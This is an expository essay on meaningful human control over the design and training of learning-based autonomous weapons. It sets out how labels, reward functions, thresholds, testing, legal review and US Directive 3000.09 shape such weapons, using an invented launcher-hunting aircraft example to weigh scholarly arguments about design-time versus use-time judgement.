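# Meaningful Human Control over the Design and Training of Learning-Based Weapon Systems

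## Learning-based weapons and the points at which people shape them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without intervention by a human operator. Navies have relied on simple ones for decades, such as shipboard guns that detect an incoming missile and fire at it faster than a sailor could. A learning-based weapon is an autonomous weapon in which at least one function that determines the use of force was learned from data or by trial and error rather than written by a programmer.

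Governments have argued at the United Nations since 2013 about how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons. Many want to require "meaningful human control", which means, roughly, that people keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, for its use of force to be theirs. There is no agreement on what this requires in practice. People exert much of their influence over a learning-based weapon before it is deployed. For example, an analyst marks which vehicles in a photograph are missile launchers, an engineer decides how heavily to penalise a mistake, and a pilot tells the developers that the display is unreadable. These are design-time judgements, human decisions made before deployment that fix how the weapon will treat a whole class of situations. A use-time judgement is a decision about a particular attack, made when planning, launching or supervising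 it. Lawyers, engineers and soldiers disagree about how far design-time judgement can substitute for use-time judgement.

### Autonomous weapons and learned functions

Autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition, as both *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress, report. Working definitions tend to resemble the American one. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular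 formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who orders a weapon to attack any launcher of a certain type therefore leaves target selection, in the department's sense, to the weapon.

A weapon's category can also depend more on the rules for its use than on its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and government policy restrict how crews use them.

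The example used here and below, including its numbers, is invented. An air force sends an uncrewed aircraft to find and strike mobile missile launchers inside a bounded area for two hours. An officer draws the area on a map, sets the time limit and launches the aircraft, but nobody approves the individual strikes.

A programmer could write some of the aircraft's software by hand, such as a rule that turns it back if it leaves its assigned area. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, describes systems built from such "if-then" rules as automatic. Rules for recognising a launcher half under a camouflage net in a slanted infrared picture are very hard to write down, so engineers have a machine derive one from examples. Learning and autonomy are separate properties, though. A munition that homes in on any radar signal from a stored list selects its own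 targets without having learned anything. A learned image recogniser may only highlight vehicles for a pilot, who then decides.

Boulanin and colleagues note that the people who configure and use an autonomous weapon will not necessarily know the exact targets, location, timing or circumstances of a strike, because the weapon's surroundings partly trigger the use of force. The officer in the example knows the area and the two-hour period, but the rest depends on how the software responds to what it senses.

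### Supervised and reinforcement learning

Engineers usually build the part that recognises launchers by supervised learning. They collect, say, 50,000 aerial images of vehicles, and people label each one with the answer the machine should give, such as "missile launcher", "lorry" or "crane". The classifier is a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an image into a probability for each label. At the start those probabilities are worthless. For each image, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier did. A common choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the labelled answer. The loss is about 0.1 if p is 0.9, and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the images many times. Finally, the engineers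 test the classifier on labelled images they held back from training.

The system learns to recognise a missile launcher from labelled examples rather than from a definition. If the annotators labelled every long eight-wheeled vehicle as a launcher, the system will learn to classify all such vehicles as launchers. Its output is a probability, so a person also has to set the threshold for a strike. With a threshold of 0.8, the aircraft will find more launchers than with 0.95, but it will also hit more lorries.

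Most current classifiers use deep learning, in which a many-layered network extracts the useful features from raw data without an engineer picking them out. Hua observes that this makes it difficult to understand how the system reaches its decisions.

Labels work less well for behaviour that unfolds over time, such as where to search, when to descend for a closer look and when to fire. Nobody can supply the right answer for each second of a two-hour flight. Engineers may turn to reinforcement learning, which is organised trial and error:

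1. At each moment the system receives a state: position, fuel, time left, what the sensors have picked up.
2. It takes an action, such as turning, descending or releasing a munition.
3. It receives a reward, a number computed by a reward function that engineers wrote.
4. The training program adjusts the policy, the rule that maps states to actions, so that actions which led to high totals become more likely.

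An episode is one run from launch to the end of the mission. Training can take millions of episodes, nearly always run in a simulator. The system is trained to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

Suppose the engineers award 100 points for each launcher destroyed and subtract 1,000 for a strike on anything else. Even with this seemingly severe penalty, and ignoring γ, a flight that destroys eleven launchers and one school bus scores higher than a flight in which the aircraft never fires. The engineers accepted that trade-off when they chose the two numbers, though perhaps none of them would defend it if asked.

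With either method, learning can stop when the weapon enters service or continue afterwards. In offline learning, engineers freeze the parameters before fielding, while in online learning the parameters keep changing in use. Hua's description of reinforcement learning as merging training with application, so that a system trains within its operating environment, fits online learning but not reinforcement learning in general. A policy can learn entirely in simulation and then stay fixed, and Hua's own example, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by playing against itself. The difference matters to anyone who has to vouch for the weapon, because testers of a frozen system examine the same software that will be fielded, whereas an online learner may have changed since the test. A frozen system can still behave unexpectedly. A classifier trained on desert images may do badly in snow because the conditions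 in use differ from those in training, a problem known as distribution shift.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The people who use learning-based weapons remain bound by international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, whatever the software does. The principle of distinction allows them to attack only military objectives, combatants, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

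A classifier that tells missile launchers from lorries helps with distinction but very little with proportionality, because it gives a launcher the same label whatever its surroundings or military value. The same launcher can stand alone in a field one day and beside a clinic the next, and destroying it may matter a great deal in the first hour of a battle and hardly at all in the last.

### Two phrases for the human part

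The term "meaningful human control" came into the debate through Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) commented on British government policy. Ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence had published doctrine in 2011 about an unmanned aircraft that watches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds. The ministry called it "only a small technical step" to let such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors, a case very close to the launcher example.

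Article 36 replied that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, and that this is clearly not enough. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It said operators and planners should have adequate information about the target area, why an object was suggested as a target, and the likely effects. A person should start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the result. One attack might include several objects, but control would no longer be meaningful if the weapon went on to further attacks that each needed timely consideration. The launcher aircraft probably fails this test, because one launch decision covers two hours and an unknown number of strikes.

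UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people had started shortening "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control", which could equally refer to control over weapon systems or over their critical functions. These are different demands, since an engineer has a good deal of control over a weapon system but none over a future individual attack.

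The U.S. Department of Defense instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a policy for U.S. forces, whereas Article 36 wanted a rule of international law, and it applies to the design of the system rather than to each attack. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that "appropriate" lacks a clear definition, which a Senate bill would try to supply. The launcher aircraft could meet this requirement if senior officials were satisfied with its limits, its interface and the training of its crews.

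Neither text is final. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the American directive to be updated within 90 days. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that states agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

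### From requirement to update

Both phrases focus on commanders and operators, but many more people are involved over a weapon's life. Enough of the American process is public to trace it using the launcher aircraft as an example.

The process begins with a requirement. A combatant commander, one of the senior officers who run US operations, reports that mobile launchers keep escaping, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses what a new weapon would have to do about it. At this point, soldiers decide how long the aircraft may fly unattended and how many launchers it must find. These decisions are the earliest form of end-user guidance, which is whatever commanders and operators tell developers about how the weapon should behave. Demonstrations, ratings and trial reports come later. For a weapon of this type, the Department of Defense also requires approval from three senior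 officials and a preliminary legal review before formal development starts.

Developers next gather images, and annotators label them. They must decide whether a decoy or an empty launcher counts as a launcher, and how many pictures of buses and cranes to include. Engineers then define the system's goal by setting the loss, the reward function and the threshold for a strike. The American directive has no step for preparing the data or setting the goal. The department requires data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, but it names no official to approve the labels or decide how heavily to penalise mistakenly striking a lorry.

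Engineers control the training. They choose the network, build or buy the simulator, decide when to stop, and pick one trained version out of perhaps a dozen. Most of these decisions are technical, but some, such as leaving civilian traffic out of the simulator, are not just technical.

Interface designers at one of the military departments decide what the operator sees and can do. The display might show the image behind each identification, or just an icon on a map. There may be an abort command, and somebody has to decide what the aircraft does if the radio link fails before the command arrives. In practice this work overlaps with training the software, which must be able to report what the operator needs to see.

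Developmental testers look for faults that engineers can still fix, and operational testers try the weapon under realistic conditions against an opponent who hides and deceives. Testers choose the terrain, the weather and the decoys, and officials decide how many errors are tolerable. After a bad result, the team may return to the labels or the reward function, so these steps do not always happen in order.

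Military lawyers carry out the legal review, the state's formal assessment of whether international law would prohibit use of the weapon in some or all circumstances. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to conduct this review. The United States is not a party but requires reviews under its own rules. Legal advice is a lawyer's informal or continuing counsel to developers or commanders, and can come at any step.

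Senior officials must approve the weapon a second time before it is fielded. A commander then decides whether to use it, in which area and during which two hours, given what is known about civilians there. An operator supervises the weapon for as long as the link holds. The commander and operator exercise use-time judgement, and in the launcher example most of it is over before take-off.

The enemy then changes its camouflage, and engineers retrain the classifier on new images. The Department of Defense requires tests after such changes, and a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, environments or targets "substantially differ" from those already approved. Retraining can change which vehicles the aircraft strikes without changing any hand-written code. Somebody has to decide whether that is a substantial difference, and the department sets no numerical threshold.

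## Arguments over whether judgement exercised before use counts as control

By the time the aircraft that searches for launchers takes off, people have already chosen the labels and penalties used to train it, its threshold for a strike and its search area, and nobody will decide about any individual launcher. Some lawyers and philosophers think such a weapon can still be under human control, because the earlier decisions are a form of control. Others think those decisions are necessary but never enough. Nearly all the evidence on this question is argument from legal texts, theories of responsibility and imagined weapons, with an occasional example from a defensive system already in service.

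### The case for early judgement

Tim McFarland, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, made the boldest version of the case in "Autonomous Weapons and Human Control" (2018). He wrote the essay for the blog of the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which does not endorse what its contributors write there. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Barring malfunctions, software determines everything an autonomous weapon does, including whether it attacks.
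2. People write that software, whether it contains fixed steps or a procedure for learning.
3. A machine cannot make decisions in the sense that a person can, so it cannot take a decision away from anyone.
4. An autonomous weapon is therefore a means by which people exercise control, even if nobody can watch it or intervene.

For McFarland, an air force that sends the launcher aircraft instead of a pilot replaces a live decision with a decision process that people specified earlier. He grants that the officer's own decision becomes broader and "more policy-like". He considers such control meaningful only if the human and technical measures together ensure that the operation follows the commander's intent and the law, and he argues that armed forces should use autonomy only as far as they can show that operations meet this condition. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning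 the Law That Governs Them* (2026), McFarland has also argued that no rule of humanitarian law seems to exclude "a degree of reliance on machines", a view that many critics could accept.

For a learning-based weapon, the second premise is the doubtful one. Programmers wrote the launcher aircraft's training program, but that program derived the boundary between launchers and cranes from 50,000 labelled images. A reader who commented on the essay asked whether a programmer's choice of software architecture "maps onto" the weapon's finding that a particular object is a military objective. McFarland told another reader that developers would have to limit what a weapon could learn and verify the result, as with any other program. He left open whether they would need to anticipate every change in its behaviour or only keep the behaviour within acceptable limits. This is a sensible answer, but it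 changes the argument by basing the developers' control on having checked the software rather than having written it, so their control extends only as far as their checks.

In his doctoral thesis, *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, Hughes (2020) extends McFarland's idea to the other people who shape a weapon. He describes four "layers of control". Political leaders decide whether to fight and under which legal obligations. Procurement teams and weapons reviewers approve the weapon for some situations and not for others. Developers decide how it recognises targets, and commanders and operators decide where and when to use it. His premises are that a weapon can do only what its programming and instructions allow, that each group further restricts what it can do, and that only lawful behaviour remains if every group applies the law correctly. He concludes that people act through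 autonomous weapons, and that existing law can regulate these weapons in most cases.

Hughes's model is technology that makes misuse impossible, such as golf carts whose satellite navigation keeps them on the paths. This model fits the launcher aircraft's search area, because the aircraft measures its position and a programmer can write a rule about it. It fits "attack only launchers" much less well, because no instrument measures whether something is a launcher. Hughes replies that developers still choose the learning algorithm and what it may learn, and that they should prevent the system from relearning the legally critical parts of the code. But the classifier is one of those parts, and freezing it preserves whatever it has learned, including any confusion about cranes.

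Hughes acknowledges the danger of bad criteria. He compares developers to the intelligence analysts who select people for targeted killing, and cites the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's finding that only five of 14 American criteria were lawful. He therefore says developers must stay in close contact with procurement teams and users. He is also stricter about commanders than his general conclusion suggests. He says they must estimate where the enemy will be and what harm civilians may suffer before they fix the time, place and munitions, so they could not use a weapon to "fish" for targets they are unaware of. The officer in the launcher example expects launchers somewhere in the area but does not know of any particular one, so it is unclear whether Hughes would find the mission acceptable.

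Building the law into code also has limits. A 2026 essay from the University of Southern Denmark about weapons that refuse orders distinguishes between preventing a person from violating the law and enabling that person to comply with it. Even if the launcher aircraft refused to fire near any clinic on its map, the officer would be no better able to judge the strikes it did carry out.

Lena Trabucco's version depends less on software. Her three-part series in International Law Studies, summarised in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, divides a weapon's life into design, deployment and tactical engagement. She starts from the premise that developers, commanders and operators all make decisions that affect whether the use of force is lawful, and that none of them can make all of these decisions. She therefore argues that control consists of all the judgements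 they embed in the weapon and its use, and that militaries should specify who makes each judgement and when.

In Trabucco's account, developers embed judgement in the training data and the interface, and if lawyers are absent then, technical staff settle questions of legal compliance. Commanders embed it in mission limits, rules of engagement and unit training, which can matter more than a last-minute intervention. Operators guide the system, observe it and terminate its operation, but in some ways they have the least control because of machine speed, fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking). Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College Press, similarly urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement process and to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation.

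Trabucco is right that control should not rest entirely with the operator. However, identifying when people can exercise judgement does not show that they exercised enough of it, and she warns that people may assume control exists when in practice it does not. An annotator, an engineer and an officer could all be careful and still cause a strike on a crane if none of them knew what the others had assumed.

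### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a test of whether such a chain of people amounts to control. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia who sees good reason to go out and help a stranger, but cannot do it, fails the first requirement, and someone who acts after brainwashing fails the second. The paper treats machines as part of the mechanism through which people act, and turns the two requirements into necessary conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

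Under the tracking condition, a weapon's behaviour must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant human reasons. For the facts, they borrow a pair of conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Applied to the launcher aircraft, these are:

- If the object were not a launcher, the aircraft would not classify it as one.
- If the object were a launcher, the aircraft would classify it as one.

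Both have to hold across a wide range of situations, not just in the test images, although a probabilistic system can qualify if it is reliable enough for its purpose. Their example of failure is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photos. The launcher aircraft would fail similarly if its annotators had labelled every long eight-wheeled vehicle as a launcher. The engineers' usual test would not reveal the problem, because the same annotators labelled the test images.

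The part about human reasons concerns what the aircraft would do if those reasons changed. Suppose the two sides agree a ceasefire forty minutes into the flight. The officer no longer has a reason to destroy launchers, so the aircraft meets the condition only if it abandons the attack. An abort command achieves this while the radio link holds, and a built-in rule to fly home when the link fails may achieve it afterwards. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a paper on automated cars, stresses that this kind of control depends more on behaviour that varies with the controllers' reasons than on a causal connection.

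Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator's. If a designer forbids strikes within 300 metres of a hospital and an officer wants one anyway, an aircraft that does not fire is tracking the designer's reasons. Design-time judgement can therefore count as control under this theory. But the theory does not settle whose reasons are relevant, and they acknowledge that people with different values can disagree about whether a weapon meets the tracking condition.

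The tracing condition requires that an outcome lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, gives the full wording, which requires that the outcome lead back to somebody's "proper moral understanding". Fischer and Ravizza add that responsible people understand that their choices affect the world and that others may hold them to account. The standard example is a drunk driver, who is in no state to make decisions at the time of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink.

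Suppose the launcher-hunting aircraft destroys a crane on a building site. A commander had required it to find 90 per cent of launchers, so the engineers had lowered the strike threshold to 0.8. Annotators had labelled some cranes as launchers. Another engineer had set the penalty for a wrong strike, and the officer had drawn a search area that included the site.

The annotators knew about the labels but may not have known that the software would fire weapons. The engineers understood the threshold and the penalty but had never heard of the building site. The officer knew about the site and expected to answer for the result, but took the term "launcher" at face value. Researchers at GIGA, an institute in Hamburg, describe a similar split, in which programmers cannot predict how learning algorithms will evolve, commanders do not understand the system's internal process, and manufacturers may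 be far from operations. Together, the people in the example knew enough to prevent the strike, but the condition requires at least one person who understood, and none of them did.

One person can meet the condition without making all the choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who rely on collision-avoidance systems that they did not build. The pilots have a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and the designers have a duty to make this check possible. If the pilots could not have known about a flaw, responsibility may trace to the designers. By analogy, if the developers tell the officer that the classifier mistakes one crane in twenty for a launcher, and the officer sends the aircraft over a building site anyway, the strike traces to the officer. If the developers knew about the problem and did not tell the officer, it traces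 to them. If nobody tested the classifier on cranes, somebody may be to blame for the omission, but nobody had the understanding that the condition requires.

The best candidate is therefore someone who receives an accurate account of the labels, rewards and errors and has the authority to say no. This could be the officer or a senior official who approves the weapon. Trabucco rightly argues that commanders do not need to code, just as they do not need to know the physics of bullets. But armies have measured how bullets scatter at different ranges, and an officer needs comparable measurements of the classifier, taken in conditions like those of the mission.

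### Whether developers can answer for a strike

If design is a form of control, responsibility ought to extend to developers. Hughes accepts this, and thinks failures of technical control can make individual developers criminally responsible, along with senior managers of the companies that make the weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the American position is that people who design or approve a system also remain accountable.

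Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini doubt that this would work in court. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), they argue that everyone from the engineers to the weapons reviewers can point to a limited role, the complexity of the system or its unpredictable behaviour. Prosecutors may then be unable to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness against anyone. McFarland himself has seen part of the difficulty. He and Tim McCormack wrote that accountability for unlawful acts "may not be easily ascribed" to combat personnel or their commanders (quoted on the Rethinking SLIC website).

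An engineer who sets the threshold at 0.8 can expect a fleet of launcher aircraft to hit some lorries eventually, but does not intend any of those strikes or know where they will happen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of liability, such as tort, require much simpler control than criminal law usually does. The engineer's employer might therefore have to pay damages even if no court could convict the engineer.

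### Why critics want a judgement at the time of use

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) sets out Article 36's position more fully for delegates at the UN talks. Roff and Moyes regard design as the first of three layers of control, followed by control during attacks and accountability afterwards. They argue that developers should make the technology predictable, reliable and transparent, and that its users need accurate information about the aim of an attack, the technology and the place where it will be used.

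Roff and Moyes argue on legal grounds that good design is not enough. Additional Protocol I places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They infer from this that humans must take precautions for each attack, which requires knowledge of a particular place and time. On their reading, a person at the tactical level must therefore apply legal judgement to each attack, and an engineer or a general at headquarters cannot do this from a distance.

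Roff and Moyes also worry that the meaning of "attack" will stretch. If an air force may call a two-hour sweep one attack, somebody will eventually say the same of a two-week sweep. Their position is weakened by the fact, which they admit, that nobody has defined in practical terms where one attack ends. Six launchers in a convoy could plausibly be the object of one attack, but six that the aircraft finds one by one across forty kilometres probably could not. Their test is unclear for the cases in between, but they do show that a commander will find the outcome harder to foresee when the area is wider, the period longer, the environment more complex or the weapon less predictable.

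Roff later wrote, for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that meaningful human control never meant direct physical control over a weapon, and was about processes and rules that people create and govern. This view is close to Trabucco's, but they still seem to differ on whether the judgement about the attack itself is indispensable.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human three functions: to act as a fail-safe against breaches of the law, to be held accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. They grade human involvement on five levels and want the highest two as the default. At the highest, a person selects and engages the targets. At the lowest, the weapon does so on its own once activated, which they consider incompatible with meaningful human control. The launcher aircraft loiters and uses learned decision-making, both of which are reasons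 for more control in their scheme. If an operator could veto its strikes, it would move up one level, but they suggest that level for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them. They also want designers to build systems whose reasoning operators can follow, so that design helps operators exercise control but does not replace them.

The fail-safe argument depends on people and machines making different mistakes. Suppose the classifier mistakes 2 per cent of lorries for launchers, and an operator who looks at the picture overlooks such a mistake 10 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the aircraft strikes only 0.2 per cent of the lorries. If the pictures that fool the classifier also fool people, or the operator approves everything, the figure stays close to 2 per cent. Amoroso and Tamburrini rely on experiments with deliberately deceptive inputs, in which learned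 systems made mistakes that a person would easily detect. An operator would help against those inputs, but might not against a decoy built to fool human eyes.

An operator may also see things that nobody could have labelled in advance. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports that some critics object that autonomous weapons cannot recognise the subtle signs that soldiers are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. An operator watching live video might notice a launcher's crew walking away with their hands up.

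The requirement for a moral agent is harder to assess. McFarland could reply that the aircraft decides nothing and that the officer is the moral agent. The dispute is then over whether the officer's general decision to destroy launchers is also a decision about the four people inside this one. Heller (2023) argues that critics tend to compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally. This weakens the claim that a human would have decided better. It is a weaker response to *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025), which considers more than violations of the law. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so a pilot may spare a launcher whose crew is clearly defeated. Engineers can program restraint for the cases they foresee, but restraint in any other case requires someone to be watching.

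### Proportionality and facts that come later

The critics' best argument concerns proportionality. Expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage vary between attacks on the same kind of target, depending on circumstances that developers do not know when they choose the labels and rewards. Developers therefore cannot decide in advance whether each attack will be proportionate. Hughes, though confident in existing law, thinks machines will never be able to make the qualitative judgements that some of its rules require, and he leaves proportionality to commanders.

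The developers can reply that, although they cannot know the facts in advance, they can program the aircraft to respond to them, for example by firing only if nobody is within 300 metres of the launcher. If the aircraft detects people reliably, the expected civilian harm is close to zero, which leaves little to weigh against the military advantage. The rule would prevent the aircraft from attacking many launchers that a commander could lawfully destroy, but in a desert, at least, it could remove most of the need for a proportionality judgement.

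A rule of this kind does not help with military advantage, because the aircraft's sensors do not show how the battle is going. The officer could decide at take-off how much risk to civilians destroying each launcher would justify, but that decision can go out of date. If ground troops capture the enemy's stock of missiles an hour later, destroying the remaining launchers would bring almost no military advantage, but the aircraft will still attack them under the original risk limit. The reward function has a similar flaw, since it gives the same 100 points for the eleventh launcher as for the first.

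### Commanders also decide in advance

A common reply to all these criticisms is that commanders have always made decisions before knowing all the facts. An artillery officer, for example, cannot recall a shell. The Phalanx, an American naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles, entered service in 1980, and Sari (2026) notes that it goes from search to kill assessment without operator input. The crew decides earlier, when they switch it on. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) makes a version of this reply by distinguishing "will-extending" from "will-offloading" systems. On this view, a weapon that nobody supervises can still extend its user's will, and would then be under meaningful human control.

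These examples show that an advance decision can be control, but they are less convincing for learned behaviour. The artillery officer chooses a place, and the Phalanx crew chooses a kind of object that is easy to describe, something flying fast towards the ship. The officer with the launcher aircraft chooses a category of target by name, but the classifier applies a boundary that nobody wrote down or can fully state. The officer has made no decision about objects that the classifier puts in the category but the name does not cover, or the reverse.

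But people also learn their concepts. A commander who orders a platoon to destroy launchers relies on the soldiers' own idea of a launcher, which nobody wrote down either. So an unwritten boundary does not by itself rule out control. Unlike a learning-based weapon, the soldiers learned the concept in much the same way as the commander, so the commander can guess which vehicles will confuse them. A soldier in doubt can also ask.

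With a classifier, the commander has to rely on tests instead. Suppose testers show it 300 lorries and it mistakes none of them for a launcher. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of making no such mistakes (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this holds only for similar lorries in similar terrain and weather, and the testers still don't know how it classifies cranes. Deciding in advance to use a learned system therefore counts as control only to the extent that somebody has evidence of how it behaves in the conditions where the commander means to use it. If the system keeps learning in service, that evidence goes out of date.

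### Which judgements people can make early

Much of the disagreement comes from treating human judgement as one thing. People can make some of the decisions behind the launcher aircraft earlier than others.

| Judgement about | Example | Can people make it before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of target | Does an empty launcher count as a launcher? | Mostly, if the class is a lawful target in nearly all circumstances |
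| Acceptable error | How often may the aircraft mistake a lorry for a launcher? | They can set the rate, but the number of lorries it hits depends on local traffic |
| Limits of use | Where, for how long and in what weather may it fly? | They can set outer limits during design and actual limits when planning a mission |
| A particular attack | Is this launcher worth destroying now, here? | Only if the other judgements leave very little open |

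Developers are well placed to define classes of target because they can spend weeks discussing decoys with lawyers and missile specialists, while a pilot may have seconds. Defining them in advance works for missile launchers, which are military by nature, but works badly for pickup trucks, which become lawful targets only through how people use them, and for soldiers, who stop being lawful targets when they surrender.

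Whether a weapon's error rate is acceptable depends on where the weapon is used. Suppose an aircraft finds 90 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for launchers. In an area with ten launchers and 100 lorries, it will strike about nine launchers and one lorry. If there are 2,000 lorries instead, it will strike about twenty of them. Engineers can promise the 1 per cent error rate, but only somebody who knows the local traffic can judge whether the result is tolerable.

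Both developers and users have to set limits on a weapon's use. Developers can rule out use in snow because they never tested the classifier in it, but they do not know where civilians will be next month. An acceptable design also does not guarantee acceptable use. Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, generate targeting data for human staff and are not autonomous weapons. According to Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, both could in principle pass a legal review, because the problem is less their design than how the military uses them, including the speed and scale.

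People exercising judgement before use can only reduce what is left to judge about a particular attack. If a scout has just reported a launcher in an empty desert and the officer sends the aircraft there for ten minutes, the decision to launch is very nearly a decision about that strike. A two-hour flight over a town leaves much more to judge, and better labels or rewards will not change that. Somebody would have to look at each target before the aircraft fires.

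## What treaties, UN texts and national policies require of design and training

States show what they accept more reliably in the treaties they ratify, the orders they give their armed forces and the texts they adopt by consensus than in their speeches about human control. Few of these documents cover the people who label images or write reward functions. Treaty law obliges most states to review new weapons and to provide lawyers for commanders. American policy covers design in more detail, but it applies only to the US Department of Defense, which can rewrite it. In September 2026, 128 states agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons, after dropping several provisions on design and learning.

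### Legal reviews and legal advisers

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I contains the main duty on weapon development. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins at the study stage and also covers a state that buys a finished weapon from a foreign company. By then the company has chosen the labels and rewards used in training, and the buyer's lawyers can only accept them, ask for changes or advise against the purchase.

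The article lets each state decide who reviews a weapon and how, and governments do not have to publish the result. Reviewers do not have to consider every conceivable misuse. Singapore's delegate noted in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the talks, that under the ICRC's commentaries, a weapon's effects are judged by its normal, intended or expected use. For a learning-based weapon, this makes the description of expected use as important as the software. If the air force tells its lawyers that the launcher aircraft will fly over desert, their approval does not cover flights over a town, where the classifier will encounter many more cranes and buses. In another United Nations transcript, Mexico's delegate defended legal reviews as a way to identify the necessary conditions of use in advance.

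The article also has no test for how much a weapon must change to count as "new" again, though a careful lawyer would want to review the launcher aircraft again after retraining that changed which vehicles it strikes.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Britain, China and Russia. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not, and states disagree about whether customary law obliges non-parties to review new weapons.

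Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires parties, in peace and in war, to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and on how to teach them to troops. The officer who sends out the launcher aircraft can therefore expect to have a lawyer to consult about the search area, but the article does not require one for the engineer who sets a 1,000-point penalty for striking a lorry.

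No article of Additional Protocol I entitles developers to legal advice. Article 36 comes closest, because a state can hardly judge a weapon during development unless someone with legal training looks at the design. But a reviewer answers one question about the whole weapon, whereas an adviser could answer annotators' questions as they label data, such as whether an empty launcher is still a lawful target. A state could comply with both Article 36 and Article 82, which requires legal advisers for military commanders, and still leave its engineers to settle such questions themselves.

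### American requirements for design, interfaces and tests

The US Department of Defense sets out more of what it expects from developers. Under Directive 3000.09 (25 January 2023), an autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Developers of the launcher-hunting aircraft would have to decide what it does if it sees a launcher in minute 119, when a munition that takes three minutes to arrive would land after the time limit. A reward function that gives 100 points for a launcher destroyed in minute 125 would train the aircraft to stay past the limit, so the engineers would have to change the reward or add a hand-written rule that overrides the learned policy.

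The directive requires the operator's interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", give feedback on the weapon's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Sari points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any assessment it reserves to the operator. The interface requirements mostly concern what the weapon is doing, not whether it is right about the target. A map with an icon marked "launcher, engaging" would arguably meet them even if the operator never saw the image the icon was based on.

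Testers must show that the weapon works as anticipated against opponents who adapt. After a change to the system, including one made through machine learning, they also rerun earlier tests to check that nothing has stopped working, which is called regression testing. This can find only the faults that the earlier tests could detect. For example, if those tests included no cranes, rerunning them will not reveal that the retrained weapon now attacks cranes.

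The requirements for training data are less detailed. Developers must keep data sources auditable and follow the department's ethical principles for AI, which include taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The department does not specify how many annotators should agree on a label or how many examples of lorries a data set should contain.

Some weapons do not need the senior officials' approval, including operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the approval for urgent military need. The launcher aircraft goes out to attack, so it would need the approval or a waiver.

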